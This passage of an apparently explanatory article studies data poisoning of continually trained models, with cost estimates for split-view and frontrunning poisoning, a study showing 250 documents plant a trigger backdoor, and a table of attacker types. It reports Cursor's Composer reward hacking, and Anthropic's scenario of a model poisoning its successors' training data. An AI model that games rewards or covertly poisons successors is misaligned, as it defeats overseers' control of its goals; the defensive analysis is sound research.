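# Data poisoning of continually trained models: how corrupted training feeds shift what a deployed model optimises

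## How a deployed model keeps learning, and what its objective is

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model serves the attacker. If a developer trains a model once on a fixed dataset, the attacker has one chance to corrupt it. Developers of many deployed models instead use continual learning, training the model in a sequence of updates on new data, often while people are using it. This data arrives through training feeds, such as crawled web text, purchased datasets, ratings and usage logs, and people outside the company produce much of it. An attacker who can reach a feed can try again at every update.

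An attacker might achieve three results, which discussions of the subject often confuse. A changed output is a different answer to a particular question or kind of question. A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and some backdoors survive later retraining. A changed objective is broader than either. It is a tendency, across many situations, to bring about something the developer did not choose. A coding model that recommends the wrong library for one task has a changed output. If it favoured one vendor's products in every sort of task, including tasks unlike any poisoned example, its objective would have changed, but showing this requires much more evidence.

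### One loop from end to end

Composer, the model behind the coding agent in Anysphere's code editor Cursor, is an unusually well documented case. It reads and edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Anysphere trains Composer on users' reactions. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a model so that its actions earn a higher numerical reward.

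The loop begins with software in the editor that records how users respond to the agent. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from sessions with the current checkpoint, the saved version of the model in use at the time. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and editor actions only if the user has Privacy Mode switched off. This rule protects confidential code but does little to establish who the remaining contributors are.

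Data pipelines then drop some records and turn the rest into rewards. Cursor has not published Composer's full reward, but the earlier *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a worked example for its autocomplete model, Tab. In the example, the developer wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

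The system then uses those rewards to calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Before release, Cursor runs the new version against test suites to look for significant regressions. One of these is CursorBench, whose tasks come from real coding sessions of the company's own engineers, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by the Cursor Research Team. CursorBench is therefore a trusted reference set, meaning data or tests that the developer controls and attackers cannot alter. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and users' reactions to it become the data for the next cycle.

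This process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. Speed matters because the method works best on data that the current model produced. Rewards for an older version's actions are a poorer guide to improving the new one, and Jackson and colleagues add that stale data raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day, the turnaround was 1.5 to 2 hours.

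Cursor reports gains from both loops. In an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users, Composer 1.5's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error for Composer. Composer's edit persistence and dissatisfied follow-ups, like its rewards, are based on what users do, so anyone able to distort user reactions on a large scale could distort the test results along with the training.

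### Two loopholes without an attacker

The same loop twice trained Composer into behaviour that Cursor did not want, with no adversary involved. In one case, the pipeline at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, and the agent often has to call tools, for instance to read a file. A failed task normally earned a negative reward, but a broken tool call removed the example from the data, so training favoured broken calls on tasks that the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping such calls in the data as negative examples.

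The other loophole was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

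The broken tool calls are the more instructive case for data poisoning because they show that removing data can redirect training as effectively as adding it. The fault lay in a filter that removed a class of examples. This changed which behaviour earned the most reward, even though the company had not written a reward for broken calls.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live use also makes cheating harder to sustain, because real users want their work done and each attempted exploit is in effect a bug report. This is a fair point about accidental loopholes, and both repairs support it. But it holds only if users' reactions honestly reflect their satisfaction, so it doesn't apply to a group of accounts that use their reactions to attack the model.

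### Whether the loop still runs

Cursor's public record after March 2026 does not establish whether it trained later models with real-time RL. It launched the next Composer model on 18 May, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on synthetic tasks and on short written hints inserted where the model went wrong, but does not mention real-time RL. Cursor's announcements of later models don't mention it either. *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes model-generated training examples and a broad range of RL tasks, and *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer RL run on problems that take many hours.

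SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August and combined the two firms' model teams, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). The product took the name Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. Composer 2 and 2.5 start from Kimi K2.5, an openly released model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* quotes a congressional report that Anysphere plans to explore phasing out such models. None of this shows that the five-hour loop has stopped, but its present status is unknown, so it is safest to treat it as a working design that Cursor documented in March 2026.

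A slower version of the loop certainly continued after that date. Grok 4.5, a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together, came out on 8 July, the date of Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and tools. Anthropic's *Data usage* says that Anthropic also trains new Claude models on data from consumer accounts whose owners have left the relevant setting on. In these loops, months may pass between a user's action and the training of a model on it, but outsiders still supply part of the data.

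### The update rule

One formula covers fast loops and slow ones:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of [ L(θ; Dₜ) + λ · d(θ, θₜ) ]

θ is a candidate setting of the model's weights, θₜ is the current setting and θₜ₊₁ is the next. Dₜ is the data that arrived for update number t. The loss, L(θ; Dₜ), measures how badly a model with weights θ does on each item in Dₜ, averaged over all the items. d(θ, θₜ) measures how far the candidate is from the current model, and λ, which is zero or greater, sets how heavily that distance counts. "Argmin" means the θ that makes the expression in brackets as small as possible.

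The penalty keeps a model from losing old abilities while it fits new data. It may be the squared distance between the two sets of weights, or a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions assign to the same outputs. Composer 2's training includes a Kullback–Leibler term. Training only approximates the minimum, by taking a limited number of small steps downhill. Some developers set λ to zero and rely on the small steps instead.

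Now let a share ε of the items in Dₜ be poison. The loss splits into two parts:

L(θ; Dₜ) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poison(θ)

At a minimum of the objective, the slopes of all its terms sum to zero. At the weights the developer would have reached on clean data alone, this means ∇L_clean + λ∇d = 0, where ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. Once the poison is included, the slope at those weights is ε(∇L_poison − ∇L_clean). Unless this is zero, the clean solution is no longer a minimum and training moves away from it, in a direction that depends on what the attacker wrote. The slope driving this movement grows with ε.

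A model with a single weight θ shows how far poisoned data can shift an update. Let each data item be a number z, the loss be (θ − z)² and the penalty be (θ − θₜ)². The new weight is then (m + λθₜ)/(1 + λ), where m is the mean of the data. Suppose the old weight is 0, 99% of the items are 0 and the attacker's 1% are all 10. The mean is 0.1, so the weight moves to 0.05 with λ = 1 and to 0.01 with λ = 9. A heavier penalty restrains the attacker, but it slows learning from legitimate data by the same factor, because d(θ, θₜ) depends only on how far the weight moves, whatever the cause. The next update also penalises distance from the shifted weight, which now belongs to the current model.

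### Where the target comes from

The loss function differs between the main kinds of training, and so does the part of the data an attacker would want to corrupt.

In supervised training, each item contains its own right answer. When a language model trains on text, the answer is the next token in the document, and the loss is high if the model gave that token a low probability. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, says that during this stage the model learns how to write code without learning to tell correct code from incorrect, even though his team tries to use mostly correct code. The data is the only standard the model is trained against, so whoever writes a document sets the target for every token in it.

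In preference tuning, people's judgements of answers determine the model's objective. The developer gathers preference data, which record which of two answers people preferred, or whether they approved of a single answer. Usually the developer then trains a reward model to predict those judgements, including for answers that no rater saw, and trains the main model to raise the predicted score. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the main model to make preferred answers more likely.

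In reinforcement learning the model produces its own actions and something else scores them. That may be a program that runs tests on the code, another model acting as judge, or a user. The loss is then the average reward with its sign reversed, so that lowering the loss raises the reward. For Tab, Jain gives the slope that training follows:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · r(s, a) ]

J is the average reward. The state s is the user's codebase at the moment of the request, and the action a is a suggestion or silence. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ takes that action in that state, and r(s, a) is the resulting reward. E is the average over states and over the model's own actions. Training thus makes each action more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Users supply the states and determine the rewards by accepting or rejecting suggestions, under a developer-written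 rule that scores an acceptance as 0.75.

Much of Composer's training is less exposed than this. Composer 2 learned by reinforcement on simulated coding tasks, with rewards for correct, concise code and additional rewards for style and communication. Its developers added more rewards during the run when odd habits appeared. An outsider can manipulate such rewards less easily than a count of clicks, though the tasks and tests still have to come from somewhere.

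### Three senses of "objective"

The Tab example also shows why "the model's objective" is ambiguous. It can mean the written reward, which is the rule in the code (0.75, −0.25 and 0), or the training objective, which is the quantity that training maximises when that rule is applied to the data. It can also mean the learned objective, which is what the trained model tends to bring about. An observer can only infer the learned objective from the model's behaviour across situations.

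An attacker can change the training objective without changing the reward code, so a review of that code would not reveal the attack. Suppose honest users accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time. Showing it earns 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 on average, so showing nothing scores higher. If one in sixteen responses to these suggestions came from accounts that always accept, the observed rate would be 25%, the break-even point. With a slightly larger share, the highest-scoring policy would show the unwanted suggestion to everybody.

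The model may then learn an objective that differs from the training objective. Jain presumes that Tab forms some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, but leaves this to the optimiser and does not check it. Cassano reports that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently than in production. This is a developer's anecdote rather than a measurement, but if it holds generally, a training score is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

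Composer's clarifying questions show how hard the last step of inference is. The written reward did not mention avoiding edits, but the training objective was highest where Composer avoided risky ones, so the editing rate fell. The editing rate does not show whether Composer had learned a general tendency to avoid penalties or only a habit of asking questions before certain edits. Finding out would require testing the model in new situations where the two would lead to different behaviour. Experiments on poisoning face the same difficulty, and many measure only the changed output.

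### What poisoning is not

Prompt injection is the failure that people most often confuse with poisoning. The attacker places instructions in something a running model will read, such as a web page or a file, and the model acts on them. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends once the text is no longer in the input. However, if a continually trained system logs the manipulated session and trains on its logs, the attacker has also put an item into a training feed.

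Reward hacking happens when the model itself exploits a flawed reward, and it needs no adversary. Both of Composer's loopholes were examples. Composer 2.5 later found two more in programming tasks it was supposed to solve unaided. It recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache in one and decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface in the other. The remedy for reward hacking is to repair the reward or the task. Under poisoning, the reward may be sensible but based on false reports. An attacker who knows of a loophole can combine poisoning with reward hacking by supplying situations in which exploiting the loophole earns a high reward.

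Legitimate changes in the data can also shift a model. Users take up a new programming language, a different sort of customer arrives, or tastes change, and the model adapts, as continual learning is meant to allow. Gradual change over successive updates is called drift, whatever its cause. Developers' mistakes can also shift a model without any attack. An earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase was accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor says the size of the advantage is unclear and has removed the snapshot for future models. In 2025, OpenAI's own training choices and feedback from ordinary users made GPT-4o sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

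Poisoning differs from these related cases because somebody corrupted the data on purpose, but that intent can't be detected from the weights. A thousand sincere approvals produce the same update as a thousand bought ones attached to the same answers. Monitoring the model can show that its behaviour has changed, but to learn whether an attacker caused the change, a developer has to investigate the data and the people who supplied them.

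## Who can corrupt the training data, and how much they need

A threat model sets out what a defender assumes an attacker can do. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, classifies them by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For continual learning, it helps to divide capability into access, budget and timing, because an attacker who controls very little data may still get many attempts.

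Access is the part of the data that the attacker can write, and it is often incomplete. A website's owner can replace a picture on the site but not the caption that a dataset's maintainer has already copied. A user of Cursor's Tab can accept a bad suggestion but cannot rewrite the reward rule.

Attackers' knowledge varies just as widely. An outsider may know only that a public dataset lists a certain page, while an employee may know which filters the data must pass and which tests will be run on the next version. Attackers who know less lose more of their poisoned data to filters.

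The poison budget is how much data the attacker can corrupt, measured as a count or as a share of the training set. An attack that needs a fixed share becomes harder as models are trained on larger datasets, while one that needs a fixed count becomes easier, because a larger dataset has more places to hide the same number of corrupted items.

Some attackers act once, for instance by altering a web page before a crawl, while others submit poisoned data for every update. An adaptive attacker also queries each new version of the model and keeps whatever worked. Frequent updates make this easier. An attacker on Composer's five-hour cycle could have checked for results the same day, whereas one who poisons web text may wait many months for a model trained on it.

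Attackers also want different things. Some want to make the model worse at everything. Others want one wrong answer, a backdoor or a shifted objective. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers an extreme case in which someone poisons the training data to give an advanced model a secret loyalty, and the model then helps that person seize power.

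The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of attacker. Its entries describe typical positions, and one person may hold several of them.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Poison budget | Timing | Goals most within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Own prompts, sessions and ratings | The model's answers and public documents | Tiny for one account, larger for a group of accounts | Every update, with a chance to adapt | A wrong or favoured answer; a small shift in the training objective |
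| Web publisher | Own pages, plus pages open to editing or purchase | Which public datasets list those pages | Hundreds of documents at little cost | Each crawl or snapshot, usually with slow feedback | General damage, a wrong answer, a backdoor |
| Paid rater | Judgements on assigned answers | The rating guidelines | The share of tasks assigned to that rater | For as long as the contract lasts | A preference for some kind of answer; a backdoor |
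| Data supplier or host | Whole files or datasets | What the customer ordered | Up to the entire delivery | Each delivery or fresh download | Any of the four |
| Insider | Data, filters, reward code and sometimes tests | Much of the training process | Limited more by colleagues' scrutiny than by volume | At a chosen moment, with the results in view | Any of the four, including a shifted objective |

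### When a model writes the data

Developers also use models to write and edit training data, so the attacker could be a model. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists this as one of eight pathways to catastrophic harm. A model working in a data pipeline could poison its successors so that they pursue a goal it chose in certain predictable circumstances. Anthropic thinks a model could also change its successors' goals in a subtle but coherent way, though this would be harder.

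A model trying to poison its successor's training data would need enough poison to change the successor's behaviour, while keeping each example subtle and the total amount of suspicious-looking data small. Anthropic's main reassurance is that it found essentially no sign of motives that would lead Opus 4.6 to try this. Its data checks give weaker protection. Automatic filters cover much but not all of the training data, and staff regularly spot-check the data by hand. Anthropic expects these checks to catch most flagrantly harmful fine-tuning data and any large volume of suspicious data, but does not think they rule out the risk.

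In the report, Anthropic also says it does not expect large quantities of undetectably subtle poison to cause acute harm, because ordinary training on clean data would probably outweigh its effect. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and Anthropic calls its understanding of the area somewhat immature.

The pathway appears again in Anthropic's later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, also lists it in a review of the Opus 4.6 report. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's researchers were using a newer internal model to generate training data, so models do have this kind of access, although the pathway describes a risk and not an incident.

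### Content that changes after a dataset is indexed

For years, most research on poisoning studied the effects of corrupted training data and assumed that an attacker could corrupt it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined that assumption and found two cheap ways to tamper with widely used datasets without breaking into a computer.

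Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with a caption for each. Every developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the maintainer publishes the list. Whoever controls an address in the meantime can put a different picture there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. An attacker can gain control of an address legally by buying its domain name after it expires.

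At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 750 million captioned images. According to the paper's text, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images across ten datasets, though some figures in its table are lower. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains held 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of faces released in 2010, but 0.29% of those in LAION-2B-en, released in 2022. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

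This attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset to see whether anyone was still downloading from them. They logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested the effect of poisoning on its own copy of LAION-400M. A real attacker could not rewrite the captions, so the test used images that already had suitable captions and were hosted on domains costing $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a separate test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both tests measured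 outputs for particular pictures, and neither checked for a wider change in the model's behaviour.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

In the other route, an attacker needs to control a page only briefly. Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use its periodic snapshots, because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is present when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning.

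The attack depends on predicting when the process will reach a given article. The researchers found that they could usually predict this to within about 30 minutes, though their estimate of the true time was itself uncertain by a similar amount. They also estimated from 18 months of past edits that around 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures, they calculated that an attacker could have placed bad edits in 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were more exposed than the English one. The median across editions was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

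These percentages estimate how much an attacker could corrupt. The researchers made no edits, and they accept that editing rate limits and account bans would probably keep a real attacker far below 6.5%. An attacker targeting only a few articles would have a better chance, because repeatedly editing the same article makes it more likely that a malicious edit is present when the training data is collected.

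If the model keeps learning, an expired domain would also be easier to keep exploiting than Wikipedia. The buyer controls the domain for as long as they pay for it, so every fresh download of the dataset includes whatever they have put there. A Wikipedia editor has to get malicious edits into each new snapshot, and each attempt gives moderators another chance to notice the accounts involved.

Some of the weaknesses have since been fixed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing hashes, digital fingerprints that let a developer check a picture against the original, and the most popular download tool added an option to run that check. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still lacked hashes when the paper was revised. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini and colleagues proposed either copying articles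 in random order or holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators corrected it, but do not report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal.

They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way. The only domain that matched the pattern belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. The study showed that access was cheap but found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

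### How 250 documents compare with 260 billion tokens

Even a small share of a text dataset can be a great deal of material. By a common rule of thumb, a language model with 13 billion parameters, or weights, would train on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. The average poisoned document in the experiments below has 1,680 tokens, so 0.1% of that dataset would be about 155,000 such documents. If an attack on a model of this size needed 0.1%, few outsiders could manage it.

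*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when the model and its training dataset are larger. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using 20 tokens of data per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the quantity of clean data without changing the model size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

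The poisoned data was designed to teach the model a simple backdoor, in which it would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tested this by comparing the model's continuations of 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

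The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Although the share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also tended to appear after models of different sizes had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

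A second set of experiments more directly separated the effect of the number of poisoned items from that of their share of the data. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the midpoint of its original training. This time the trigger was meant to switch the model's output from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5% and measured the attack success rate, which is the percentage of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Runs with very different shares of poison had similar success rates after training on the same number of poisoned items.

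Packing many poisoned items into the same training step made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive steps that contain some poison, but leave this for further study. If they are right, an attacker who can add only a little poison at a time is at no disadvantage.

### Why the count mattered more than the share

The update rule offers one possible explanation. The poison's average push on each training step is proportional to its share of the data, ε, and the number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of items in the dataset, n. The total push is therefore roughly proportional to ε × n, the number of poisoned items. If the developer doubles the clean data, ε roughly halves and the number of steps roughly doubles, so the total stays about the same.

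This works only if the clean data do not counteract the poison. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so clean documents teach the model little about what should follow it. In the one-weight model of the previous section, the clean items did counteract the poison, so the result depended on the poison's share of the data. By the same reasoning, share should also matter when an attacker wants to change the answer to a question that thousands of clean pages already answer.

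Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. They point instead to evidence that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution from extra clean data. Both effects may contribute, and the experiments do not separate them.

A later study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), tested whether poisoning could shift opinions that clean text also influences. Researchers added posts favouring one of two named entities to the public discussions in a training set. Before any poisoning, a model with 65 million parameters preferred that entity in 55.3% of tests. The figure rose to 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. Small amounts of poison produced only small shifts, and each tenfold increase added to them, with no sudden switch like the one between 100 and 250 documents. Because these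 figures cover only one model size, they don't show whether the effect depended on the absolute amount of poison or its share of the training data.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

After pretraining, the initial training on web text, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples that teach it how to answer questions and when to refuse. Souly and colleagues repeated their test at this stage with a more harmful backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly released model from Meta, to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

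They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the German-language backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Curves fitted to the fine-tuning results imply that the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. That quantity rises only from about 1.9 to 2.4 as a dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

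The developer's settings mattered more than the volume of clean data. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. When the researchers raised OpenAI's learning rate multiplier from 1 to 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. This is the trade-off already seen with the penalty λ.

Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly through fine-tuning. A block of them at the end also worked if it contained at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it had little effect if the learning rate had shrunk by then. In the Pythia pretraining experiments, with the learning rate held constant, the model learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned steps, whether it had already completed 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 steps. Longer clean training had not made the model harder to poison, which matters for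 any developer who keeps updating an old model.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed these backdoors. Across eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned Pythia model's scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's. In its coverage of the Opus 4.6 report, NDTV quotes Anthropic as expecting backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be especially hard to catch.

### What the 250 documents do not show

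The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from testing one easily learned behaviour, producing gibberish, which requires no judgement or planning, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated backdoor, such as one that makes an agent take harmful actions in a particular setting, would need more poisoned documents.

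The study shows harmful behaviour only in fine-tuning, where an attacker who could write some of the examples got a model to comply with dangerous requests after a trigger. The pretraining experiments used backdoors that produced gibberish or German because a model fresh from pretraining will continue harmful text anyway, so the researchers could not have told a harmful backdoor from normal behaviour until after safety training. A harmful backdoor that a web publisher planted through 250 online documents would therefore have to survive all the later training stages, and the study does not demonstrate such an attack from start to finish.

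Some results suggest that poisoning may not easily survive later training. In one study, researchers simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack's success rate almost to zero for Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo. In the propaganda study, fine-tuning also removed much of the effect, leaving less than 15% of the shift in larger models and about 40% in the smallest. However, training on German questions in effect targets the behaviour the attacker taught, and a developer who doesn't know the backdoor would find it much harder to choose such examples.

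Souly and colleagues also did not test for a changed objective. They measured what a model did when one phrase was present, and they wanted it to behave normally the rest of the time. That is nearly the opposite of a broad shift, which would have to appear across many situations and compete with clean data in all of them. Their count of 250 poisoned documents should therefore not be used to estimate how many it would take to change what a model generally tends to bring about.

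### Attempts outside the laboratory

The clearest documented case is Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or as legitimate. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that spammers had tried to mislead the filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate, with at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that attackers deliberately targeted a training feed, because it comes from the company that runs the filter. Bursztein's account does not establish how much the attacks changed the filter's decisions.

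Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous but less clear case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness in the system. Users certainly manipulated Tay's output, but some of the worst messages came from people who simply told it to repeat their words, which requires no training. Without a technical account from Microsoft, nobody outside the company can say how much of the rest came from updates to the model, so Tay is weak evidence of poisoning.

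The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, in such volume that some researchers suspect chatbots are the intended audience. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time, and that several cited its articles. A chatbot that links to an article has usually found it through a search while composing the answer, so its weights need not have changed. The evidence therefore points mainly to search results as the source of the false claims. The articles may also have entered training data, but NewsGuard's test could not distinguish between the two routes.

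Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who ran a small experiment in 2026. The journalist published a false article on a personal website, claiming to rank first among hot-dog-eating tech reporters, and leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots more likely found the article through search than learned the claim in training. Even Composer's five-hour loop learned from users' sessions, not from newly published web pages. If search was responsible, the chatbots would stop repeating the claim once the page no longer appeared in the results.

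Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, aims to do general damage to AI models through their training data. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), it asks website owners to link to pages of deliberately incorrect material, which AI companies' crawlers then collect. Futurism, citing The Register, reports that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. Other site owners only want to make scraping not worth the cost. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that feeds crawlers generated nonsense for this purpose.

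These projects are good evidence that people are willing to poison web text, but much weaker evidence that they have succeeded. Red Hot Cyber writes that Poison Fountain's material ends up in training sets, but does not identify a model that trained on it. Futurism describes the harm as possible in theory, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also treats damage to future models as a possibility. For the poisoning to work, a crawled page must still pass the developer's filters, and the model must learn something from it that later training does not remove.

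## Steering a model through user feedback

User ratings reach a model more directly than web pages do, because developers collect ratings for training. But a rater controls less than a web publisher does, since a thumbs-up contains none of the attacker's own text and applies only to an answer the model has just written. Whether an attacker can steer a model within these limits depends on how training turns ratings into weight changes.

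### From a tap to a training signal

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained versions of its chatbot on heart reactions. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers assembled a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a message would receive one. They then trained the chatbot to raise that estimate, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

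Because hearts are rare, each one has a large influence. The dataset had about 100,000 messages with hearts, so accounts that supplied 1,000 of them would have controlled about 1% of the positive examples. Han and colleagues did not test such an attack. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety score to limit the damage, partly because filtering out hearts given to unsafe answers had helped only marginally.

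In live tests, hearts rose by 9.7% when the heart score had a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at a weight of 0.3, but the higher weight also reduced helpfulness more. Even with no attacker involved, this training, when pushed too far, taught the model to collect hearts with closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

### The KTO and DPO formulas

Two methods that train the chatbot directly on ratings, without a reward model, are Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single ratings, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers. Both compare the model in training with a frozen reference copy, usually the version from before preference tuning began:

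g(x, y) = log [ π(y | x, θ) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. π(y | x, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ answers x with y, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference copy's probability of doing so. The value of g starts at zero and becomes positive if training makes the answer more likely.

KTO minimises this loss:

L_KTO = E[ w · ( 1 − σ( b · β · ( g(x, y) − z₀ ) ) ) ]

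E is the average over all rated answers. b is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and w is the weight the developer gives to that kind of rating. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises from 0 to 1. The baseline z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference copy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The positive number β sets how soon further movement stops reducing the loss.

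Training therefore makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. Each rating has the most effect when g equals z₀, and the effect weakens slowly as g moves away from z₀. With β = 0.1, it falls by about 80% once g exceeds z₀ by 30. For a 30-token answer, this means each token has become roughly 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who keeps approving the same answer will therefore keep making it more likely for some time.

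DPO minimises a different loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · ( g(x, y₊) − g(x, y₋) ) ) ]

y₊ is the answer the rater preferred and y₋ is the one the rater rejected. E is now the average over pairs, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the gap between the two answers. Only that gap matters, so the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes rarer. Suppose the preferred answer drops from a probability of 1% to 0.8% while the rejected one drops from 20% to 2%. DPO counts this as an improvement, although the model now gives the preferred answer less often.

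### Why a rating needs an answer to act on

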